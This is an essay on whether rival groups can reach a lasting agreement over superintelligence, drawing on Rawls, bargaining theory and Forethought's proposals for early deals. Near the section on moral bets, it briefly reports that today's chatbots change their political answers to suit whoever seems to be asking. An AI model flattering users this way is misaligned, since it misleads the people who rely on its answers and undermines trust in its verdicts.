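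The bigger change has been among politicians and AI companies. On 3 September 2026 Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

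Sanders unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would monitor advanced AI systems, have dangerous abilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

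On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model and paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

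Neither company has given up much yet. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI's plan depends on other companies joining, and they already disagree about the details. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Within a week, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this measure would miss much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Still, companies that compete to build the most capable AI rarely offer to limit it, and in 2023 neither joined the call for a six-month pause.

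### Shared alarm or shared values?

Sanders wants a permanent ban, while both companies would go ahead once they had adequate safeguards. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast could support either position. Ruth and Ivan show why the difference matters.

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 30% chance of a disaster that would be worth nothing to either of them, and that a long delay would cut this to 10%. Ruth values a safe superintelligence at 100, because it could fill the galaxies with blissful minds, and a future without one at 1. Ivan values the safe superintelligence at only 50, because of what people like Ruth might do with it, and a future without one at 90. With these invented numbers, they would rate the options like this:

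| Policy | Ruth | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Build it now | 70 | 35 |
| Delay, then build it | 90 | 45 |
| Never build it | 1 | 90 |

Both prefer a delay to building it now, so they would give the same answer in a poll and might march together for a pause. But Ivan's favourite policy, a ban, is the one Ruth likes least. If researchers removed the danger completely, she would see no reason to wait any longer, but he would still want the ban. Progress on safety, which they both support, would therefore expose their disagreement.

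The polls are better evidence of shared alarm than of a shared view of the future. People have many different worries about AI, some unrelated to superintelligence. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A generous payment from a public fund might satisfy a worker who fears for her job, but it wouldn't address the fears of someone who expects AI to kill everybody.

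But alarm depends on some shared values. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and the Pope, Sanders and the heads of OpenAI all say that humans should stay in control of AI. This agreement may be enough to support rules against the worst outcomes for a long time, but it helps much less in deciding which humans should be in control.

A Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters wanted to develop AI carefully, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. If the country did slow down, one of these would have to decide when it was safe to speed up again, and none has the support of even a third of voters.

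## Is the present agreement a truce or something firmer?

Ruth and Ivan both want a long delay before anyone builds superintelligence, but neither knows whether the other would still respect the delay after becoming the more powerful of the two. Rawls asked much the same question to distinguish a truce from a firmer kind of agreement.

### Would each side keep the terms if it became dominant?

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each state keeps the treaty out of self-interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

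His main example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. When they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either would have stopped if it had become dominant. Something similar later happened in France, where the king allowed Protestants limited freedom of worship in 1598 and let them hold fortified towns. The crown had broken their military power by 1629, and Louis XIV banned their worship in 1685.

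In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the terms for reasons drawn from its own values. Rawls imagines three groups that support the same basic liberties. One believes that faith must be free, and another follows a liberal philosopher such as Kant or Mill. The third has no complete philosophy, but thinks that fair political cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. These groups also share principles of justice, whereas Sunstein's judges may agree only on who wins a case. Each group would still support those principles if it came to dominate the others, so their agreement meets Rawls's test of being "stable with respect to changes in the distribution of power".

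The philosopher Kurt Baier thought that Americans did not agree on principles of justice, but did agree on how to make laws and how courts should settle disputes. In 1989 he called this agreement a "constitutional consensus". *Constitutional consensus* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that the agreement is more than a truce because people value these procedures for their own sake. This consensus is narrower than an overlapping consensus and easier to reach. The entry cites evidence that the vast majority of Americans share something like it. Rawls later described it as a stage on the way from a truce to an overlapping consensus.

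Suppose Ruth and Ivan agree to let an elected assembly decide what happens to distant galaxies. If their agreement is a modus vivendi, Ruth will obey the assembly until she can safely ignore it. If it is a constitutional consensus, she will accept a vote against her because she thinks people should settle such matters by voting. If it is an overlapping consensus, she and Ivan also share principles that limit what the assembly may do to the losing side.

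Rawls doubted that utilitarians like Ruth could pass his test, because restricting some people's liberties might produce the most welfare. He hoped they might still support basic liberties as an indirect way to increase welfare. He also thought that groups who would fail the test do little harm while they are small and likely to stay small. Capable AI makes this less reassuring, since a small group that controlled the best systems might become dominant without persuading many people to join it.

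The test concerns changes in power, but a plateau also has to hold when new options appear. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, assumes that people enter political society "only by birth and exit only by death". Ruth's digital minds might enter by copying and never die. She and Ivan could both be sincerely committed to equal votes for all citizens, whoever was in power, and still disagree about whether a million copies of one mind should get a million votes.

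### How a truce can turn into a consensus

Rawls thinks people can begin with a truce and slowly come to believe in its terms. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil strife. Most had never worked out exactly how their political views followed from their religion or philosophy, and Rawls thinks this looseness helps people value a constitution because it works well, before they ask whether it fits everything else they believe. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their other beliefs and keep the constitution.

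On Rawls's account, a liberal constitution earns this loyalty partly by putting basic rights beyond ordinary political bargaining. A group that wants to keep those rights negotiable shows that it is ready to reopen old conflicts when it is stronger. The constitution also encourages people to compromise and to argue from evidence that everyone can check. Trust grows as each side sees the other keep the terms. Rawls suggests that it is hard to believe people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

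Ivan might likewise find it hard to go on thinking of his digital colleagues as a waste of matter if he worked with them for years and they seemed to treat him fairly. The Mormon rejection of polygamy also began under pressure and outlasted it, although that pressure came from prison and confiscation, not from fair cooperation.

Rawls expects the change to take generations. He also assumes that no group has enough control of the state to impose its own doctrine, that resources are moderately scarce, and that people have a lot to gain by cooperating. Capable AI could alter all these conditions. A government that could police a country with machines would depend much less on its citizens' consent, and it might gain that ability long before two hostile groups had learned to trust each other.

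Some philosophers doubt that the process would produce enough stability even in normal times. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that an overlapping consensus cannot secure the steady moral support that Rawls needs from it.

### Is a truce enough?

The philosopher John Gray thinks liberals should aim for a modus vivendi. In a passage Ferrara quotes, Gray distinguishes toleration as the pursuit of an ideal form of life from toleration as a search for "terms of peace among different ways of life". He puts Rawls in the first tradition and Hobbes and Hume in the second, which he prefers. On his view, many kinds of regime can pursue peaceful coexistence, and Ruth and Ivan would only have to find terms they could both live with, even if they shared no principles of justice.

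Adam Przeworski and other political scientists have shown how such an agreement could survive changes in power, even among people who care only about their own interests. Suppose a party wins an election and is tempted to cancel the next one. It might hold back because it expects to be in opposition again one day and will then want the protection its opponents have now. It might also expect the attempt to fail, because judges, soldiers and many of its own voters would refuse to cooperate. Those people defend their opponents' rights partly because they want others to defend theirs.

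This is a good reply to Rawls's comparison with a treaty. A state that grows stronger gets its new power from its own army and economy, but a party that wins an election holds power under shared rules. Each party agreed to those rules in advance, expecting to win sometimes and lose sometimes, so a change of government need not give anyone a reason to abandon them.

The argument assumes that the winners expect they might lose later and that they need other people's cooperation. AI could remove both conditions. If Ruth's side won control of an AI workforce and an AI army, it might never have to face another election, and it would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse its orders. A truce might therefore work very well in ordinary politics but fail when one victory could be permanent.

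### Why a side that is losing ground may attack

A truce can collapse before anyone is dominant. One side may attack simply because it sees it is about to become much weaker.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed, whereas a cheated customer can go to another shop next time.

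Fearon shows that, without an authority to enforce agreements, peace between two such sides can last only if the advantage of attacking first is smaller than their combined losses from fighting. Suppose a side wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if it waits, an advantage of 20 points. If each side would lose the equivalent of 15% of what they are fighting over, their losses add up to 30%, and some division would leave both unwilling to attack. No division would do so if each would lose only 5%, because their combined losses would be 10%.

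Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that such surprise attacks have the same cause as wars that a declining state starts to stop a rival from overtaking it. In both cases, a large and rapid shift in power makes it impossible for one side to rely on the other's promises.

Suppose two sides share a pie worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both pies. The side that is about to weaken has a 70% chance of winning, and it would lose 20 from the war, win or lose. Its expected gain from fighting now is 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120.

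Next year the weakening side's chance of winning will fall to 10%, and a war would cost it 10, so fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. To keep the peace, the rising side could give up all of this year's pie, which is worth 100. It could also promise a slice of next year's, but it could then keep everything, because the weaker side would have nothing to gain by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the weakening side, and it attacks now.

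| Its chance of winning next year | What it can count on next year | Most that peace can offer over both years | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 30% | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 40 | 140 | 120 |

If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 50%, it keeps the truce. If the rising side also loses 20 by fighting the war in the first row, it can expect 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. Both sides would prefer a guaranteed split of 130 for the declining side and 70 for the rising side, but nobody can guarantee it.

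How fast power shifts can matter more than how deeply the two sides disagree. In the table, neither side cares what the other gets, but they stay at peace if power shifts slowly. Now suppose their values are closer, so that the weakening side values anything the other gets at 40% of what it would be worth in its own hands. If a rapid shift would cut its chance of winning to 10%, it still attacks, because fighting now is worth 144 to it and peace at most 140. The depth of disagreement also matters, since peace would hold despite the rapid shift if the weakening side valued what the other gets at more than 50%.

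How slow the fall must be for the truce to hold depends on how much is left to divide. Suppose there were seven yearly pies, and fighting meant a loss of 10 for each pie left to divide. A fall of 10 percentage points a year would then be enough to start a war, because fighting at once would be worth 420 and peace at most 400. If the fall were five points a year, the truce would hold. Even a slow fall could end the truce between Ruth and Ivan, because the galaxies they may divide later are worth far more than anything Ruth could give him this year. The risk would be much smaller if Ivan wanted only one galaxy and could defend it himself.

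Powell extends the argument to bargains over things that affect later bargaining power. His examples include Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such territory weakens its position in the next negotiation. Advanced AI chips might work the same way. If Ivan's country sold its best chips to Ruth's, it would earn money now but might have to accept worse terms later.

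Better information doesn't always prevent these wars. Powell points out that Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made a series of concessions to try to satisfy him. As Britain became more certain of his aims, it became more willing to fight.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk that one state will attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence first. This is plausible if a government expects to lose nearly all its power within a few years, but the government would also have to believe that an attack would work and that it could survive the response. In the two-year example, if the weakening side lost 50 from war instead of 20, fighting now would be worth only 90, so that side would keep the truce even with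 its chance of winning about to fall to 10%. A war between nuclear powers could do far more damage than that.

### Two agreements about AI

Nobody can give one side total power to see what it does. But we can look at how people behave when they gain some power, and ask whether their own values would give them a reason to keep the terms if they gained more.

People as different as the Pope and the heads of OpenAI agree that humans should stay in control of AI. Ivan agrees because he wants the future to belong to humans, and Ruth because an uncontrolled system might fill the galaxies with something she considers worthless. She would still have this reason if she became dominant, so the agreement is likely to pass Rawls's test.

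The best evidence comes from leading AI companies, because they are closer to this kind of dominance than almost anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have given up little so far through the restraint they offered in November, so it is only modest support. A company with a clear lead would provide stronger evidence if it gave up a very profitable system because it couldn't show that the system was under control.

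Even an agreement that passes the test could fail in a close race, because people who want to avoid losing control of AI may still risk it. Suppose Ruth values a future her side controls at 100, a future her rivals control at 10, and a disaster at 0. If she had to either build now or let her rivals win, she would build unless the chance of disaster were above 90%. If she were already dominant, she could wait until the system was safe. The danger here comes mainly from the two sides being nearly equal, which Rawls's test doesn't examine.

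The agreement that chatbots should be politically neutral is more likely to fail, because whoever runs the government can try to decide what counts as biased. Many Democrats would probably say that Trump's order defines ideological dogma in a partisan way. The parties have also swapped places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI, which suggests that many people's trust depends on who holds power.

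Some evidence suggests the agreement is firmer than a truce. Given the ratings in Hall's experiments, voters might keep to it where their leaders would not. The Cato Institute's researchers opposed letting the FTC judge chatbots' neutrality even while the agency shared their dislike of Colorado's law, though perhaps only because they worry about who will run the agency next.

Even if the agreement on neutrality is only a truce, it could last a long time. Each party expects to lose the White House again and knows that its opponents could then write the tests.

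## Should rivals bind themselves before the disagreement becomes live?

If Ruth and Ivan suspect that their agreement is only a truce, they could sign a binding deal about the galaxies now, while neither knows whose side will be stronger. They could also agree to decide nothing yet, so that everyone has time to think. Signing early carries a serious risk because the deal would rest on values that either of them might later regard as mistaken. Waiting carries a serious risk too, because they may learn whose side is stronger long before they work out who is right.

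The argument for an early deal is largely that it insures each rival against losing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, recommend sharing some of the gains from superintelligence while nobody is sure who will build it. They apply the same reasoning to power, since most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power. The gains from such a deal shrink as people learn who will win, so Forethought's 2026 paper on early deals concludes that people will make some of them early or never.

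### The case for waiting

Ord and MacAskill are the best-known advocates of waiting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend a long time working out what it wants (the "Long Reflection"), and only then try to achieve it.

MacAskill described the long reflection in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) excerpts in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, and MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes just as bad. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled other stars. If humanity survives for a billion years, that is proportionally as long as seven hours in an 80-year life. He hoped people with very different values could all support this plan.

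Ruth might accept a delay of 10,000 years if she were sure it would end. But Ivan would get nearly everything he wants while it lasted, so he would have little reason to end it. The economist Robin Hanson raises this problem in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and people who grew up in an unchanging world might come to think it ideal. Hanson also argues that ordinary choices add up to irreversible changes within a few decades, so only something like a world government could prevent those changes.

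Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the big decisions before it could start reflecting on them. For example, it might need a world government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and much longer lifespans to persuade 500 generations to wait. He adds that anyone who expects a rival to break the pause has a reason to break it first.

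A long pause might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that false beliefs lead to losses in war and commerce. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or make the believer look good. The essay is a deliberate search for what could go wrong, and it assumes the pause would stop most economic growth, which MacAskill doesn't clearly propose.

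Another objection concerns who would be in charge after the wait. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor criticises the argument that preventing extinction lets wiser descendants choose what to do. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, most terrible futures have already been avoided, and that the greater danger is that such people never get control. Keeping options open benefits whoever has power later, so Ivan would gain little from it if Ruth's side had won by then and had no interest in his arguments.

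MacAskill has since proposed much shorter pauses. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month, then decide whether it needs another. One commenter warns that people who want fast progress might oppose even the first month if its supporters openly hope to extend it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as only one way to put society on course for an excellent future.

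MacAskill also supports some early deals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, warns against leaving every problem to superintelligent AI, partly because some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will hold power. So the practical question is which decisions to make early.

### Betting on what will matter

Sharing power is only one of the early bargains that Forethought considers. People could also make deals that depend on how rich the future turns out to be, as Bob did when he gave up some of his gains in a rich future for a guaranteed minimum in a poor one. Such deals can work even between equally cautious people, if they value money differently in different futures. Suppose Clara cares more than David about having money in a future where it could relieve a lot of wild animal suffering. David could agree to pay her if that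 future arrives, and she could pay him if it doesn't. A charity that worries about fast AI progress can do something similar by buying options on AI companies, which pay out when its work is most urgent.

Bargains over the answers to moral questions work in much the same way. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that the world's total wellbeing is what matters, in which case Ava thinks each unit will do 100 times as much good. Ben values a unit equally in either case. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if total wellbeing is what matters, in exchange for 6 of hers if it isn't.

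| | High-stakes case (10%) | Low-stakes case (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava, without the deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ava, with the deal | 100 | 44 | about 1,040 |
| Ben, without the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben, with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

Ben gains very little and ends up with nothing in the high-stakes case. If he were risk-averse, with satisfaction equal to the square root of his resources, he would refuse 6 units but accept 12, which would still leave Ava with an expected impact of about 1,034.

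Ava can only about double her impact by trading with one equally rich partner like Ben, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market of people like Ben, she could sell everything she had in the low-stakes case and hold 500 units in the high-stakes case, which would multiply her expected impact by about nine. Because the high-stakes case has a 10% chance of happening, trade could never multiply her expected impact by more than ten, even if each unit did a trillion times as much good in that case. Two superpowers making such a deal would also be limited to about doubling their impact, because neither could buy more than the other owned.

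Someone also has to announce the answer. Forethought suggests that the two sides could choose an AI developer they both trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The deal would lapse if the model couldn't reach a verdict. But today's chatbots change their political answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. And if there are no independent moral facts, the verdict may depend mainly on how the developer trained the model, in which case Ruth and Ivan would argue about which model to use instead of about the galaxies.

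### Who would enforce a deal between superpowers?

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken promises to weaker ones. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to a country that could take control of nearly everything. Forethought therefore considers ways to stop either side from gaining that much power, or to punish a side that tries.

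The two powers could grow in step, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 5 a year to Ruth's side. If she breaks it, she gets 12 in the first year but only 1 a year afterwards, because Ivan's side retaliates. Compared with keeping the deal, she gains 7 in the first year and then loses 4 a year, so she is worse off overall within three years. But if a single breach would win her everything, worth 10 a year permanently, she would gain 5 every year, and the breach would be more tempting the more she cared about the future.

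Rivals can grow in step only if no single breach would be decisive and each side can see what the other is building. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check compliance with their nuclear arms treaties, and they limited missile defences so that each stayed open to attack. AI may be harder to monitor, because a better training method might not show up in satellite photographs as a missile silo does.

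A long future can also make it harder to agree on terms, and a treaty about galaxies would cover a longer future than any previous agreement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that states expecting to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily but have more reason to hold out for a better one. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley found support for a related problem in an experiment where people repeatedly divided resources while their bargaining strength changed. When further rounds were more likely, they wasted more of the possible gains, because their inability to guarantee future shares mattered more.

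A shorter deal would lower the stakes. The two powers could agree only on resources they expect to use within 20 years and promise to negotiate again before then. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project. But whoever is stronger at renewal can demand better terms. Both sides know this from the start, so they may race to get ahead, and the original deal might collapse.

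AI systems might also let a government bind itself. Each side could give such systems the power to retaliate against cheating even when its leaders would prefer not to. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system had a similar purpose in nuclear war, but AI could match its response to the size of the breach. A government could even install systems that would damage its own economy or armed forces if it broke the treaty. Its rival would still have to check that these systems would do what the government claimed. Published rules for the systems' behavior could help, but only if outsiders could verify that the systems follow them. A mistaken accusation of cheating would be very dangerous if no human could stop the response.

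In the most ambitious proposal, both powers would jointly design AI systems to command an impartial military force that upholds the deal. Any force strong enough to restrain two superpowers would give enormous power to whoever captured it. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the AI systems tamper-proof and their aims easy to check, though nobody can yet do this reliably. The powers could instead merge some of their functions until each depended on the other, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. But dependence takes a long time to build, and each side might want to merge its AI and army last.

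Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these devices would work, but is more hopeful than not. It also recognises that leaders might reject the best ones simply because nobody has tried them.

### Contracts over wealth that doesn't exist yet

Private citizens can use courts to enforce agreements, but courts may not help them trade wealth they don't yet own. Whether such a trade could work depends largely on how people would acquire stars or sunlight. If governments auctioned them, Ruth and Ivan could each place money with a neutral third party today, and the winner could use it to bid. Radio frequencies offer a precedent. People treated the first serious proposal to auction them as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

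If a government instead gave every citizen an equal claim to the stars, today's money might hardly matter. If Ruth and Ivan each staked $10,000 and each later received a claim worth $10 million, they would have bet only 0.1% of that windfall. To bet more, they would have to promise part of the windfall in advance, and Forethought concludes that common-law courts today would probably not recognise such a promise. Private arbitrators could rule on it, but they couldn't force the loser to pay.

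A government might also keep the stars in public ownership, so that nobody could buy or sell them. Ruth and Ivan could then trade only political support. Americans can usually agree to swap votes as long as no money changes hands, and Forethought guesses that the law would also allow swaps that depend on how the future turns out. Ruth and Ivan would each have to trust the other to vote as agreed.

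### Deciding before people understand

Even a deal that courts could enforce might be unwise. Most countries don't let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Adults may be in much the same position when they trade away claims to galaxies. Someone might sell her claim because she can't imagine what she would do with a galaxy, and later think of many uses for it. If AI had taken over paid work by then, she might never earn enough to buy it back.

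Better-informed people could take advantage of this. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. The citizens had started with equal claims and traded voluntarily, and equal claims to the stars might become just as concentrated in the same way.

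Treaties can also preserve bad terms. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that passing space treaties now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write better ones. Expiry dates reduce this risk, but they bring back the problem that the terms depend on who is stronger at renewal.

Forethought considers several safeguards, including a test that would limit these deals to people who understand what they are signing. Doctors and lawmakers already argue about how much understanding to require for assisted dying or organ donation, and a test for trading galaxies would be at least as controversial. A strict test might also reserve the gains for people with the best education or advisers.

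A simpler rule would cap what anyone could stake at 10% of their future claim. Ben could then sell Ava only 5 of his 50 high-stakes units. At the original price, her expected impact would rise from 545 to about 594 instead of 1,040. The cap would remove about nine-tenths of her gain, but it would protect Ben from losing nearly everything through a decision he didn't understand.

Courts can already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but rarely for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests that future courts could apply a broader rule, or that the parties could let an agreed AI model cancel a deal that was unwise when they made it. It would be hard to tell a mistake from bad luck. If Ben knowingly risked ending up with nothing, he lost a fair bet. If judges cancelled the deal out of sympathy, Ava would have agreed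 to give him 6 units in the low-stakes case and got nothing in return in the other, and people would stop making such deals.

### Separate societies, or only a procedure

Ruth and Ivan could seek a more limited agreement than a bargain over the whole future, such as living under separate rules. In 2018, MacAskill considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He thought the result would probably be pretty good, but he worried that many people might fail to find the correct moral view, if there is one.

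In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also recommends a variety of societies with fairly free migration, because where people move is evidence of where life is better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* replies that a pleasant society with very few births could look like the best one while depending on other societies to raise its future citizens. MacAskill suggests that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest, but such rules could shut people out of the places they most want to join.

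Communities could also stay in one country and use differently configured AI systems, much as Leibo and colleagues recommend. Ivan's assistant could treat digital minds as tools while Ruth's treated them as possible persons. This would work well for conversation and personal advice, but it would not settle whether a digital mind from Ruth's community could own a house in Ivan's, or what Ivan could do if he believed her community was mistreating such minds.

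Separation in space has the same limits, and someone would still have to enforce the borders. OscarD, a commenter on finm's (2026) forum post of the summary, thinks rival powers spreading through space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources racing to claim them. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give each side's values some weight in its decisions. He thinks moral trade would be easier inside a single system. But if its designers made a serious mistake, people would have no rival system to turn to.

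The other modest option is to agree only on how to decide. MacAskill imagines the leading AI country inviting representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution that would cover space and the rights of AI systems. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then meet again. Ruth and Ivan could both support such a convention, since each might hope to persuade the delegates.

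One commenter objects that a temporary constitution could gradually lock in the future, first for a month and then for a year. MacAskill himself warns that a government sure of ten years in power might use them to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure 40. A temporary constitution would therefore have to limit what the people in charge could do to extend their power.

The procedure would also favour someone. If the convention had to be unanimous and nobody could settle space until it agreed, Ivan could get his way by refusing every proposal. If a simple majority could decide, he might lose everything in one vote. The rivals would have to decide whether digital minds could send representatives. Agreeing on a procedure would probably be easier than agreeing on the galaxies, but they would repeat much of the same dispute when choosing the voting rule.

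Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on finm's post, proposes fixing only the general principles of an exchange and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. He agrees that some useful deals may be possible only early on, but expects wise deals to look quite different from those in the paper. His approach would avoid settling many details too early, but Ivan would have to trust judges he has never met to decide what counts as fair to Ruth.

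### How much has to be settled now?

An early deal could guarantee the loser much less than half and still do a lot of good. In the earlier model, two powers have equal chances of winning, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. If they promise only that the winner will leave the loser a minimum share, each side still faces a gamble. The last column shows the guaranteed amount that each side would value as much as that gamble.

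| Share promised to the loser | What the loser gets | Value to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 995 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A promise of just 1% makes the race almost ten times as valuable to both sides, and the winner has far less reason to break it than to break a promise of half. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about generosity. If a state became rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, giving that 0.1% rather than nothing would matter enormously, while raising the amount to 10% would matter much less.

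A small guarantee would also leave most of the future open for people to think about. It would suit Ivan if he wanted only one galaxy, but it would do little for two sides with linear values. A winner who cares nothing for the loser and fears no penalty would not give up even 1%.

The two sides may still be able to reach a deal late. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a promise by AI companies to share very large profits, and finds that it can leave both the companies and society better off even if the companies adopt it when competition is well underway. That result gives some hope for late deals between superpowers, though superpowers, unlike companies, have no courts to hold them to their promises.

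Michael Dickens also commented on finm's post. If the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, he would want them first to agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. Ruth and Ivan both want a long delay too, but they might learn during the delay which side was likely to win. They could guard against that by signing the small guarantee before the delay began.
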